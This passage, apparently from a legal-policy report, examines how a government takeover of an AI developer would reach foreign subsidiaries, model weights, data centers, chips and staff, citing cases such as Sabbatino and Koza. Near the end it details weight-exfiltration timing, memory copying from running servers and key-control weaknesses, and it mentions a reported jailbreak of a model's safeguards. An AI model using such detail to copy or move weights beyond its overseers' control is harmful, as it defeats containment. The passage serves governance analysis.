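Koza is an extreme case, because most directors of foreign subsidiaries are employees with no special shares, who would probably follow instructions from a new board or resign. But Ipek needed only two £1 shares and a change to the company's constitution to block this route, and he had both in place 45 days before he lost control of the parent. Governments usually debate a takeover of an important company for much longer. If Northmoor's founders expected one, they could try to give themselves a similar share in the English subsidiary while they still controlled the parent.

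The delay would also harm an AI developer more than it harmed Koza Altin, because a model's weights may be out of date within a year, while gold in Alaska will still be there in ten. The $100 transfer shows another risk, since a director with access to the weights could send a copy to a company in another country much faster than a mining project can be transferred. A court could order the director to delete the copy, but it would be hard to know whether others existed.

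Anyone planning a takeover could look for these shares in advance, because British companies must file their constitutions on a public register. An entrenched share might also be useful to a host government. Britain could ask for one in Northmoor's English subsidiary in return for its cooperation, and the share would give it a veto over the directors without having to buy the company.

The value of such a share is uncertain. Ipek's accountant valued Koza Ltd at just over £65 million and suggested that Koza Altin would pay 10 percent of the company's net assets, or about £6.5 million, to avoid further disputes. Thompsell was "entirely sceptical" of these figures. The share could keep Ipek in office, but it would not let a buyer appoint anyone else. Thompsell accepted only that it was probably worth well over £1, because it was a nuisance to Koza Altin and protected Ipek's salary.

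### Rival boards and the question of recognition

In Koza, nobody disputed which government ruled Turkey, but the Delaware case *Jimenez v. Palacios* (2019) involved a dispute over who was Venezuela's president. Venezuela's state oil company, PDVSA, owned the American refiner Citgo through a chain of Delaware companies. In January 2019 the United States recognized Juan Guaidó, the head of Venezuela's National Assembly, as the country's president, although Nicolás Maduro still held power in Caracas. Guaidó appointed a new board to represent PDVSA. That board used PDVSA's shares in the first Delaware company to replace its directors, and the changes then passed down the chain to Citgo.

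Directors from the Maduro period asked Delaware's Court of Chancery to declare them still in office, arguing that Guaidó's appointments broke Venezuelan law. The court ruled that it had to accept the US president's decision about who governed Venezuela. Under the act of state doctrine, it also had to treat that government's appointments to PDVSA's board as valid, so it could not consider whether they broke Venezuelan law. The new PDVSA board's votes in the Delaware companies therefore counted, and Guaidó's officials controlled Citgo even though Maduro's still held PDVSA's headquarters and oil fields.

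English courts also follow their own government on who governs a foreign state. Flaux mentions a case in which they accepted Guaidó as Venezuela's president because the British government had recognized him. This would rarely matter in a takeover by the United States, because every major host country recognizes its government. It would matter more if a coup or a disputed election left two groups claiming to govern the home state. Each could then appoint a board for the AI developer, and different host countries might deal with different boards.

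American courts have been less accommodating when a foreign government seized a private company. In 1960 Cuba took over the five leading makers of Havana cigars and appointed officials to run them. American importers still owed money for cigars shipped before the seizure. Federal courts in New York awarded that money to the former owners, most of whom had fled to the United States, and let the Cuban officials collect only for later shipments. The US Supreme Court recounts these rulings in *Alfred Dunhill of London v. Republic of Cuba* (1976). In *Bandes v. Harlow & Jones* (1988), a federal appeals court in New York likewise sided with an exiled owner of a Nicaraguan manufacturer against its government-installed managers in a dispute over money held in New York.

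Under the reasoning in Williams & Humbert, the debts would have belonged to the companies, whoever ran them. The American judges instead treated the change of management as an attempt to take property in the United States without paying for it. The Citgo ruling is consistent with this, because Venezuela had owned PDVSA all along and the only question was who represented it. The American approach could affect a British takeover of a London AI developer with a subsidiary in Texas. An American court would probably accept the new board if Britain had paid the former owners fairly. If Britain had paid nothing, the former owners would have a reasonable chance of persuading the court to protect the Texas assets from the new managers.

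### Anthropic's two controlling classes of shares

To control some AI developers, a government has to take shares other than the ones investors buy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to go public in October 2026. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026) describes a structure that gives public shareholders almost no control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share held by the seven co-founders' company carries 50.1 percent of the vote.

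If the US government bought every Anthropic share on the stock market, it would still have less than half the votes on most matters and could not choose most of the directors. The same would be true of a public fund that owned half of Anthropic's ordinary stock, along the lines of Senator Sanders's bill, unless Congress also changed the special rights. The government would need the trust's shares or power over its trustees to replace the board, and the founders' share to win most other shareholder votes.

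The founders' share might not keep its power in the government's hands. The founders' control ends once their holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If five of the seven resigned in protest, the extra votes could disappear three months later. Whether a seizure would have the same effect depends on the wording of the company's charter and on whether Congress overrode it. The trust's power has no end date, but the company can amend it.

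These are mostly questions of American law. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and an English court asked to recognize its new directors would first consider whether they were validly in office under the law that governs the company. Both sets of special rights are in the parent, where American law can reach them, whereas Ipek's share was in the foreign subsidiary, beyond the reach of Turkish law. Taking control of Anthropic's parent would therefore give the government the parent's votes in its foreign subsidiaries, and the founders could use a veto abroad only if one of those subsidiaries had its own entrenched share.

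### Compensation and recognition

The former owners' claim to be paid for the company is mostly separate from whether the takeover has effect abroad. The Fifth Amendment requires the US government to pay just compensation when it takes private property. Northmoor's shareholders could sue for this in an American court, but the case might take years, and meanwhile the new board would be running the company and voting its shares in England. An English court would not normally make the new directors wait until the owners had been paid. Flaux notes that in an earlier case about the Russian oil company Yukos, the Court of Appeal refused to extend the human-rights exception to seizures without compensation.

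Control shares could be hard to value in such a lawsuit. The founders' share in Anthropic, for example, has a lot of power for the amount of stock it represents. If the government took only that share, it and the founders could disagree widely about the price, as the two sides did over Ipek's.

A host state that resists a takeover can face claims for compensation. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, British ministers can review, block or undo changes in the control of companies in Britain, including changes made through a foreign parent. Buyers of AI companies may need approval in advance. Taking over Northmoor Inc. would give the US government indirect control of the English subsidiary, so Britain could recognize the US government as Northmoor's owner and still order it to sell the subsidiary. LetterOne, an investment group founded by Russian billionaires, had to sell a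 British broadband business on national security grounds. The company told the UK Supreme Court that the government had unlawfully deprived it of the business's market value, according to Law360's *LetterOne Says UK Must Compensate It For Forced Sale*. Ministers could face a similar argument about the price if they forced the United States to sell Northmoor's English subsidiary.

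## Property abroad that a takeover does not reach

A takeover through the parent's shares works because no property abroad has to change owner. Taking a company's foreign assets directly is harder, as is dissolving the company and giving its business to a state agency. Suppose Congress transfers all the worldwide property of Northmoor Inc., the fictional AI developer, to a new federal agency. The agency would get Northmoor's American data centers, patents and bank accounts. The territorial limit would probably prevent it from getting the company's British patents or London bank account.

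This limit follows from the act of state doctrine. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on the Act of State Doctrine* explains that in the United States, the doctrine covers only acts that the foreign government fully performed on its own territory. A court still hears the case, but it cannot disregard such an act for offending American public policy. If the property is in another country, the government has issued a decree but has not completed a taking, so the doctrine does not apply. The court where the property is can then decide under its own law whether to give the decree effect, and courts have nearly always refused.

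### Sabbatino and the Hickenlooper Amendment

The US Supreme Court gave the doctrine its modern form in *Banco Nacional de Cuba v. Sabbatino* (1964). In 1960 an American commodity broker, Farr, Whitlock, agreed to buy sugar from a Cuban company owned mostly by US residents. The United States cut its sugar quota for Cuba that July, and Cuba retaliated in August by expropriating the company while a ship off the Cuban coast was loading the sugar. Cuba would not let the ship leave until Farr, Whitlock signed a new contract to pay a Cuban state bank. The broker signed and collected the money from its own customer, but then refused to pay the bank. Another Cuban state bank sued for the money in New York.

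The lower courts ruled against Cuba because the expropriation violated international law. It was retaliatory, discriminated against Americans and did not provide adequate compensation. The Supreme Court reversed. It held that American courts may not examine a recognized foreign government's taking of property "within its own territory", even if the taking violates international law, unless a treaty or similar agreement supplies the rules.

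The court's main reason was the separation of powers. The president can negotiate compensation for every American who lost property, but a judge can help only those whose property ends up in the United States, and a ruling might disrupt the negotiations. The court also worried that traders would not know whether they could safely buy goods that a foreign state had seized.

The disputed money was in New York, but Cuba won because the sugar had been in Cuban waters when Cuba took it. The result depends on where the property is at the time of the taking. By the same reasoning, if the US government seized Northmoor's servers in Texas and later shipped them to another country, the government would still own them.

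Congress disliked the result and passed an amendment sponsored by Senators Hickenlooper and Sparkman, which the president signed on October 7, 1964. Under the Hickenlooper Amendment, courts generally may not use the act of state doctrine to avoid deciding a property claim based on a taking after January 1, 1959, that violated international law. The amendment led to new litigation over the same sugar in *Banco Nacional De Cuba v. Farr* (S.D.N.Y. 1965).

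The amendment helps foreign owners more than a country's own citizens. The D.C. Circuit (2025) noted that the amendment left in place the rule that a state can take its own nationals' property within its borders without violating international law. If Britain took over a London AI developer without paying, American shareholders might be able to challenge the takeover in an American court, but British shareholders could not rely on the amendment.

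Courts disagree about whether the amendment covers property that never entered the United States. In 2010 Venezuela took over the Venezuelan business of the American drilling company Helmerich & Payne, including 11 rigs. According to Helmerich & Payne's *Brief in Opposition* (2026), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the amendment applies wherever the property is, while two other federal appeals courts and two state courts had earlier limited it to property in the United States. In May 2026 Venezuela's state oil company asked the Supreme Court to settle the question, in *Petróleos de Venezuela, S.A. v. Helmerich & Payne International Drilling Co* (2026).

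### A dead king's account and a brewery's trademark

Unlike the property in *Sabbatino*, the property in the Second Circuit's *Republic of Iraq v. First National City Bank* (1965) was outside the country that seized it, so the territorial limit mattered. Revolutionaries killed King Faisal II of Iraq on July 14, 1958, and five days later the new government confiscated all the dynasty's property. The king had $55,925 at Irving Trust in New York, which also held 4,008 shares in a Canadian investment fund for him. Iraq claimed both, but Irving Trust gave them to the administrator of the king's New York estate, and Iraq sued the administrator.

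The act of state doctrine did not protect Iraq's decree confiscating the king's money and shares, because the property was in New York when Iraq issued the decree. Judge Friendly called a confiscation decree "the very archetype of an act of state", but American courts give effect to one against property in the United States only if it is consistent with American law and policy. The king's Iraqi nationality gave Iraq grounds to ask the court to consider the decree, but did not oblige the court to accept it.

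Friendly found that the decree failed the test. He cited the Constitution's guarantees of due process and its ban on bills of attainder, which are laws that punish particular people without a trial. He accepted that these provisions bind American governments and not Iraq's, but treated them as evidence of American policy. He reasoned that foreigners who leave property with American custodians are entitled to expect courts to follow that policy unless there is a very strong reason not to.

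In *Maltina Corporation v. Cawy Bottling Company, Inc.* (1972), the Fifth Circuit extended this protection to the owners of a company that may no longer have existed. Nueva Fabrica de Hielo had made beer and malta, a dark non-alcoholic drink, in Cuba since 1885 and had registered its Cristal trademark in the United States in 1957. After Cuba confiscated the company's assets in October 1960, all but one member of its executive committee fled to the United States, where they recovered money from two New York bank accounts and an American debtor. The company's president, Julio Blanco-Herrera, whose family owned 55 percent of the shares, assigned the trademark to a new company, Maltina. When Cawy Bottling began selling its own Malta Cristal in 1968, Maltina sued.

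The trial judge ruled for Cawy. An expert had testified that a Cuban company dissolves when it loses all its capital, so Nueva Fabrica had ceased to exist in 1960 and could not assign a trademark later. The appeals court reversed. If American courts accepted the dissolution for this purpose, Cuba could deprive the owners of American property just by dissolving the company at home. The court therefore treated the dissolution as an attempt to take the trademark, and held that taking it without compensation would violate a basic principle of American law. It suggested that the former owners had kept a right to the trademark, or that the company still existed in the United States for practical purposes, but did not rely heavily on either explanation.

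The Fifth Circuit explained the territorial limit by what a state can do on its own. Cuba could seize a brewery in Cuba, but it needed American help to complete the seizure of an American trademark. Crockett, in *Extraterritorial Expropriations*, objects that the sugar money in Sabbatino was also in New York, where a court could have kept it from Cuba. He thinks a better justification is that a state expects less deference over property outside its territory, so refusing to recognize a seizure there is less likely to offend it.

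Crockett also criticizes the policy test. American courts reject foreign decrees by citing the US Constitution, which does not bind foreign governments, and hardly consider why the foreign government acted. He would have them weigh both countries' interests, the owners' reasonable expectations and the need for good relations between states. This approach would probably help a government that took over an AI developer to contain a dangerous model, since its reasons would be stronger than Iraq's were for taking a king's savings. It would also make the result harder to predict, a serious drawback if officials must quickly decide whether they control an asset.

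### When the president agrees to a foreign seizure

The main American exception to the territorial limit depends on an agreement between the president and the foreign government. When the United States recognized the Soviet Union in 1933, the Soviet government assigned to the US government the American assets of Russian companies it had nationalized. New York's courts had refused to give effect to such seizures. But in *United States v. Belmont* (1937) and *United States v. Pink* (1942), the Supreme Court let the US government claim the assets, because the president's agreement with the Soviet Union took precedence over New York's policy. The money was to benefit Americans whose property the Soviet government had confiscated.

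The Second Circuit found nothing comparable in the Iraqi case, where the State Department had left the question to the courts. These decisions suggest that if Britain took over a London AI developer and wanted its Texas data center, an agreement with the US president might help more than arguing the merits of the British law. A treaty alone would not let a British court give an American takeover the same effect, because treaties do not change property rights in Britain unless Parliament legislates.

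### Where courts locate intangible property

A building's location is obvious, but a debt or a patent has no physical location. Courts use different rules for different kinds of property.

| Property | Usual location | Northmoor example |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | Where a court can make the debtor pay | An English customer's unpaid bill is in England |
| Registered share | Usually where the company is incorporated or keeps its share register | Shares in the English subsidiary are in England |
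| Patent, trademark or copyright | The country whose law grants the right | A British patent is in Britain |
| Trade secret | Unclear | A training method known to staff in two countries |

The rule on shares is another reason for a government to take over the parent and leave the subsidiaries' shares where they are. The territorial limit would apply to an American law that transferred the English subsidiary's shares directly to a federal agency.

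Paper certificates can complicate this. King Faisal owned shares in a Canadian fund, but Friendly treated them as located in New York because the certificates were there and apparently only an American court could order the bank to hand them over. He did not consider how a Canadian court would have treated the decree, partly because Iraq had not asked him to treat the shares differently from the money.

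Courts have repeatedly let the original creditors collect debts that a foreign state tried to take over. In an earlier Cuban case that the Fifth Circuit discusses in *Maltina*, a tobacco company's owner recovered $100,000 from a cigar maker in Tampa even though Cuban officials had taken control of the company. In *United Bank Limited v. Cosmic International Inc*, the trial court let two Pakistani banks collect about $530,000 from debtors in New York, although Bangladesh had tried to seize the debts.

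The answer may differ if the debtor also does business in the country that made the seizure. The Second Circuit left the question open because nothing showed that Irving Trust had an office in Iraq or had to answer to Iraqi courts. It could matter a great deal for an American takeover, because many of Northmoor's foreign customers might have American offices. The new owner could perhaps sue them in the United States without asking a foreign court to recognize the takeover.

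The location of patents, trademarks and copyrights is easier to determine. Mok (2005), in *Foreign Act of State and Public Policy Exceptions*, explains that these rights exist in the country whose law created them. Northmoor's American and British patents for the same invention are therefore separate property, and an American decree could transfer only the American one.

Trade secrets do not fit this rule well, because no state grants them and no register lists them. They are information that a company keeps confidential, and they can be in several countries at once. If the US government took Northmoor's American copy of a training method, the English researchers would still have the method on their computers and in their memories. The English subsidiary's right to keep using it would probably depend on its contracts with the parent and on English confidentiality law. Model weights raise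 a similar problem.

### English law and the effect of compensation

English courts apply the territorial limit more strictly than American ones. In *Peer International v Termidor*, which Mok analyzes, American-owned music publishers claimed the British copyright in a large number of Cuban songs, mainly under agreements that composers had made between the 1930s and the 1950s. A Cuban law of 1960 required publishers to submit such contracts for approval within 60 days or lose their rights. A Cuban publisher, Editora Musical de Cuba, argued that this law had returned the rights to the composers, and that Editora and its licensees could claim the copyright through them.

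The Cuban side argued that the publishers had exploited poor musicians, and that English courts also refuse to enforce some grossly unfair contracts. It therefore asked for an exception where a foreign law serves a policy that England shares. The Court of Appeal refused in 2003. Its reasons, listed in Law Gazette's *Jurisdiction*, included that an exception would put English property law below a foreign state's law, require judges to assess the merits of foreign legislation, and make ownership uncertain.

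When property lies outside the foreign state, an American court asks whether the foreign act fits American policy and could decide that it does, but an English court following *Peer* does not apply a policy test. For property inside the foreign state, English judges have more freedom than American judges to object, because they can refuse to recognize a gross violation of human rights. The American doctrine has no general public policy exception, although the Hickenlooper Amendment allows challenges under international law.

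The Cuban publisher later won a trial over the British copyright in 14 songs, according to 8 New Square's *Peer International Corporation v Editoria Musical De Cuba* (2007). The Court of Appeal had already ruled that the 1960 law could not take away the American publishers' British copyright, so the Cuban publisher must have won on other grounds. A company backed by a foreign state can still own British property under ordinary copyright and contract law.

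It is less clear whether fair compensation would overcome the territorial limit. The best English precedent is *Lorentzen v Lydden* (1942), on a wartime Norwegian decree requisitioning ships. A Norwegian official sued a London firm for backing out of an agreement to charter one of the ships. The judge found that the decree was not confiscatory and gave effect to it in England, partly because Britain and Norway were fighting a "desperate war for their existence".

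Later judges rejected this reasoning. During the same war, the Dutch government in exile issued a decree in London that transferred Dutch-owned property to itself, to protect people living under German occupation. The British government approved, but an English judge later ruled that the decree had not transferred a Dutch bank's gold in London. In *Peer*, the Court of Appeal said that *Lorentzen* was wrongly decided. Mok thinks a real emergency might still justify an exception, because *Peer* concerned only songs. This is reasonable, but a government could not safely rely on it when planning a takeover.

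New York's highest court was more generous to a Dutch wartime decree in *Anderson v. N.V. Transandine Handelmaatschappij* (1942), giving effect to it over property in New York because it aimed to protect the owners' assets from the Germans. Like *Lorentzen*, the case involved a wartime ally, so it is weak support for recognizing a peacetime takeover of a healthy company. Still, it shows that an American court can accept a foreign decree over local property if the court approves of the decree's purpose.

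In Iraq's case and in *Maltina*, the courts objected to taking property without payment, and neither had to decide whether to recognize a taking at a fair price. Compensation would therefore remove the main American objection, but it would not guarantee recognition. It would probably not help a direct seizure of property in England, because the court in *Peer* rejected any public policy exception.

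### Two companies claiming the same business

If a seizure does not reach property abroad, the former owners may use that property to rebuild the business. The former owners of the Koh-i-Noor pencil business did this after Czechoslovakia nationalized their factory in České Budějovice in 1945. A state company took over the factory, the debts and the right to use the old name. The nationalization decree also required former owners to rename their own company if its name was hard to tell apart from the state company's.

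The former partners had already left the country and later formed a French company. One of them, Princess de Rohan, had become British by marriage and received compensation under an agreement between Britain and Czechoslovakia. The Czechoslovak authorities treated the others as Germans and paid them nothing. In *Fabrique des Crayons Koh-I-Noor v Koh-I-Noor Tuskárna L and C Hardtmuth* (1959), before a Norwegian district court, the French company claimed the sole right to use the trade name in Norway. The case also raised the question of whether the company had waited too long to sue.

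Carl Zeiss, the German optics maker, split in a similar way after the Second World War. Its original factory in Jena became a state company in East Germany, while managers who had moved west rebuilt the business in West Germany. Both sold products under the Zeiss name. In 1968 a federal court in New York ruled that the western business owned the American trademarks. The Fifth Circuit later quoted that court's view that fairness to the owners can matter more than technicalities in such cases.

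A direct seizure of Northmoor's assets could have the same result. The US government would own the American business, while the founders might set up in London and claim the British trademark and patents and the money British customers owed. Some researchers might join them. Taking the parent's shares instead would probably avoid such a split in England, given the ruling in *Williams & Humbert*.

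If Britain took over a London developer without paying for it, the former owners might still challenge its claim to the developer's property in the United States. Besides the rulings on Havana cigars, they could cite a case that the Fifth Circuit relied on in Maltina. In that earlier case, Hungary had confiscated a partnership, and its former members sued to protect their American trade names. The court refused to let Hungary obtain American property indirectly by seizing ownership of the firm.

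## Weights, data centers, staff and customers in other countries

Other companies own most of the buildings and many of the chips that an AI developer uses, and an engineer with the right password can copy or delete a model without owning it. A government that took over Northmoor, the invented developer, would therefore need to know who owns each asset, who can physically control it, and which state's law applies to it.

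### Where the leading developers operate

Anthropic has its head office in San Francisco (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). By September 2025 it also had offices in Dublin, London and Zurich, and the Zurich office reportedly worked on AI research (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic to triple international headcount, add offices following latest funding round*, 2025). Structure Research's *Anthropic opens offices in APAC; India and Australia; compute implications* also lists offices in Japan and South Korea, and plans for offices in India and Australia.

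The company rents most of its computing power. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while the leases it had signed but not yet begun came to about $321.4 billion at the end of June. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports these figures, along with about $265.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchase commitments. The filing's measures overlap, so adding them would overstate the total. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the compute commitments in the amended filing at $895.4 billion.

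The data centers built specifically for Anthropic are in the United States, starting with Texas and New York. Abroad, it has relied on cloud companies. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Sub-Processors* reproduces Anthropic's list of the outside companies that handle customer data. The list shows Amazon, Google and Microsoft each providing cloud infrastructure "worldwide" for all products. The Decoder's *Anthropic is building its first data center team outside the US* reports that Anthropic has since advertised for data center contract specialists in London and Sydney.

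Copies of Claude's weights are very likely on several continents, because a data center has to load a model's weights to run it, and Amazon lets customers run Claude in its European and Asian data centers. Developers do not publish exactly where the copies are.

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (June 2026), so the evidence on where it operates comes mainly from company statements and outside trackers. Stargate, its data center program with Oracle and SoftBank, has seven American locations. The most advanced, in Abilene, Texas, was running at about 0.6 gigawatts in April, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). The main foreign site is in Abu Dhabi. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated in November 2026, lists it as under construction and projects that it will reach 1 gigawatt in early 2028.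 The site's chips probably belong to G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company partly owned by the state investor Mubadala.

By April 2026, OpenAI had pulled out of a British project and then a data center at Narvik in Norway, according to W.Media's *After UK exit, Stargate pulls out of Norway data center deal* (2026). Under the plan in OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway*, Nscale and Aker would own the Narvik data center equally, and OpenAI would only buy computing capacity from it. Microsoft is now leasing 30,000 chips at Narvik and Google is taking the London site, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity*. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* lists a planned site in Argentina, but it also still lists Norway.

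Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its ultimate parent, Alphabet, is a Delaware corporation. Google owns many of its data centers, including sites in Ireland, Finland and Singapore. If the US government took Alphabet's shares to get the AI lab, it would also get a search engine and YouTube. Britain could pass a law taking over DeepMind's British companies, which employ many leading researchers, but this would not give it the weights of the Gemini models on Google's servers.

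### Copies of the weights

Northmoor Inc. probably owns whatever rights exist in its weights, since research subsidiaries usually assign their work to the parent. Trade secret law protects weights that a company keeps confidential. It is less clear whether copyright covers a file of numbers that a training program produced. The disks that store the weights belong to a cloud company or landlord, but under the contract the customer normally keeps the rights to its files.

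A developer encrypts its weights to stop the data center's owner from reading them. When a server starts, it fetches a key from a separate system, decrypts the weights and loads them into its chips' memory. If the new American board controls the key system, it can withhold the key, and the copy in the UAE will not load again after a restart. But a server that is already running has usable weights in its memory, so local engineers could leave it on, keep using the model and perhaps copy the weights. Newer chips can encrypt their memory, which makes copying harder, though researchers have broken some of these protections with equipment attached to the server.

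Control over the keys depends on administrator accounts. Only a few employees may be able to issue keys, start servers or delete files, and the new board needs their cooperation or the cloud company's. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are American, so the US government could expect them to accept the new officers' instructions and reset the accounts. A UAE company with its own account system might want to hear from its own government before doing the same.

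The order of these steps matters because copying is fast. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters would be a one-terabyte file, which an administrator could send abroad in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. If Northmoor had capped outgoing traffic from those servers at 10 megabits a second, the transfer would take more than nine days. A government would therefore want to replace the passwords before announcing the takeover. A developer that limits outgoing traffic in normal times also makes a takeover safer.

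A government that wants to contain a dangerous model has to secure every copy of its weights. If there are ten copies and the government has an independent 95 percent chance of securing each, its chance of securing all ten is only about 60 percent. It also has to know how many copies exist. Logs may show where Northmoor sent the weights, but they cannot prove that nobody made another copy.

A host state can also interfere with deletion. Northmoor may normally delete its own files in Norway, but if a Norwegian court has ordered it to preserve them, for example as evidence in a lawsuit, deleting them could put its local managers in contempt.

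### Leased buildings and partner-owned chips

A government that takes over a developer with rented data centers gets the leases, and might then have to deal with several owners, judging by Anthropic's arrangements. Under Anthropic Direct, the company leases chips and has someone else operate them in a dedicated building. One provider is an American company in the Fluidstack group, which Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) described as UK-based. Funds that Macquarie manages and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, will jointly own the business for other planned sites, initially in the United States, with Anthropic as the main tenant.

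Foreign ownership would be a minor problem for the US government at these sites, since American law applies to buildings on American soil, but the bills might be a bigger one. Global Data Center Hub found that some of Anthropic's power and data center arrangements last 20 years, require payment even for unused capacity, and do not cap fuel costs. A new board that stopped paying could lose the space to a competitor. At Narvik, Microsoft moved into capacity once intended for OpenAI.

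The US government would find it harder to take control of the data center in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI developed Stargate UAE with G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, in close coordination with the US government, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*. If the United States took over OpenAI, it would acquire the company's contractual right to use computers there, but the UAE could still tell G42 to stop serving the new management. G42 could then wipe the servers and use them for something else, and the US government would have a claim for breach of contract.

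The host state also controls the site's surroundings. It can cut off the electricity, send in police or order the operator's staff to stay at their posts. From abroad, the developer can stop its own programs, cancel passwords and delete files, but it probably cannot disable the chips. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch. If the Americans acted before anyone copied the weights, a remote shutdown would therefore leave the UAE with a working data center but no Northmoor model.

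### Chip export licenses

The United States has more influence over chips that have not yet been delivered. Since late 2023, the Commerce Department has required a license to send advanced AI chips to the UAE and dozens of other countries. The rule also covers chips made abroad with American technology. In May 2025 the department dropped a Biden administration rule that would have extended licensing to most of the world, but licensing still affects how many chips Abu Dhabi can get. Epoch AI wrote in November 2026 that reported export agreements suggest G42, Oracle or both can acquire 100,000 state-of-the-art Nvidia chips a year.

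The department can attach conditions to a license, such as who may use the chips and how the site must protect them, and can later suspend or revoke it. If the UAE refused to let Northmoor's new board delete the weights there, the US government could hold back the next shipment. This would be a serious threat while the site is half empty, because the UAE would be giving up more chips than it already has. It would weaken as the site filled up but would not disappear, because chips go out of date within a few years.

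Other hosts would have less reason to worry. The 2023 rules did not require a license for ordinary sales to Norway, so the United States would have to change them before it could threaten an ally this way. The UAE has some leverage because it agreed to invest in Stargate's American sites as part of the same deal. It could also turn to Chinese suppliers, although their chips are less capable.

### Ordering the parent to act

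On June 12, 2026, the US government used export law to direct Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The directive covered all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Fortune (2026) identified the Commerce Department as the source. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that night because it saw no other way to be sure of complying.

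Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and had been used to find only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It called the directive a misunderstanding but obeyed it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

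The government partly lifted the ban two weeks later. By then it was controlling which companies could use the models, and OpenAI had agreed to let it screen the users of a new OpenAI model (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*). The Commerce Department removed the restrictions on June 30, after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

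Within hours, the government changed what Anthropic's customers around the world could use, without taking over the company or needing the agreement of any foreign court or ministry. It did this by ordering a company in its own territory to act. If the company refuses, the state can punish it and its officers at home. The territorial limit does not prevent such an order, because the order does not change who owns anything abroad. The parent carries it out with the accounts, contracts and votes it already has. A government might not need to own Northmoor to have it delete the Norwegian copy of its weights.

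The June directive was easy to carry out, though. Anthropic switched the models off from the United States before any host state had time to object. Orders that depend on a foreign subsidiary have been harder to enforce. In 1965 the US Treasury told the Fruehauf Corporation of Detroit to stop its French subsidiary from delivering truck trailers bound for China. The subsidiary's French directors, who were in the minority, went to court. French judges took control of the subsidiary away from its American parent and appointed a temporary administrator to complete the contract, partly because breaking it could have ruined the subsidiary and put hundreds of people out of work.

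France went further in 1982, when it ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser Industries, a Texas company, to ship compressors for a Soviet gas pipeline despite American sanctions. The subsidiary shipped them, and the United States cut it off from American goods and technology. A UAE order to keep Northmoor's servers running would put the data center's owner in a similar position.

### The CLOUD Act and blocking laws

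American law can require a company to hand over data it stores abroad. In 2013 investigators obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails, which were stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and a federal appeals court in New York sided with the company in 2016. The case was before the Supreme Court in March 2018 when Congress settled the question with the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act. The act requires providers of communications or remote computing services to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States.

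Possession and custody mean that the provider holds the data. Control is broader. It includes a legal right to obtain the data from someone else, and some American courts also accept a practical ability to get it. A parent usually controls a wholly owned subsidiary's files because it can tell the subsidiary to hand them over. If an American cloud company stores Northmoor's weights in Norway, it probably controls the encrypted file. A UAE company with few American ties might be beyond the reach of an American court, but Northmoor could control the copy in the UAE through its administrator account.

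The CLOUD Act would still be of little use in a takeover. Investigators need a warrant, subpoena or court order under existing law, usually in a criminal case. The act requires providers to disclose customers' data, but it gives the government no power to run a company, stop a model or delete a file. It also does not require providers to decrypt data that they cannot read. At best, the government would get another copy of weights that it could find more easily in Northmoor's American data centers. The act's test of "possession, custody or control" may be more useful than the act itself, because Congress could write a takeover law that required the parent to secure or delete every copy that met the test.

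Some host states have *blocking laws*, which forbid people to comply with certain foreign orders. A 1968 French law makes it a crime to send commercial or technical information abroad as evidence for foreign proceedings, except through official channels. The EU's 1996 blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, mainly on Cuba and Iran. China's Data Security Law forbids giving data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without official approval.

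The European rule that comes closest to covering weights is in the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025. It requires cloud providers to take steps to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data in the EU if that access would conflict with EU or national law. Weights would presumably count as non-personal data in most cases. The duty falls on the cloud company, so the rule may not stop Northmoor from deleting or retrieving its own weights.

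A company that faces conflicting orders from two governments will probably compare the penalties. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1987, in a case about the French aircraft maker Aérospatiale, that a blocking law does not prevent an American judge from ordering a company to produce evidence. France can fine a company at most €90,000 for breaking its blocking law, and has very rarely prosecuted anyone. If an American judge fined the company $200,000 a day for disobeying, it would lose less money by breaking French law. China's law is a stronger deterrent because China can shut down a company's local business or detain its managers.

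The location of the person carrying out the order also matters. If Northmoor's engineers in California can delete the Irish copy themselves, Ireland can only respond afterward. If a technician in Dublin has to delete it, the technician can refuse, and Irish law may require them to.

### Researchers and their visas

A takeover does not give a government the right to make researchers work. Researchers at Northmoor's English subsidiary are employed by that company, and their contracts would continue on the same terms under English law after the US government replaced its board. But they could give notice, and an English court cannot order an employee to work. It may enforce a reasonable clause that bars an employee from joining a competitor for a few months. Such clauses are generally void in California, where many of Northmoor's American staff would live.

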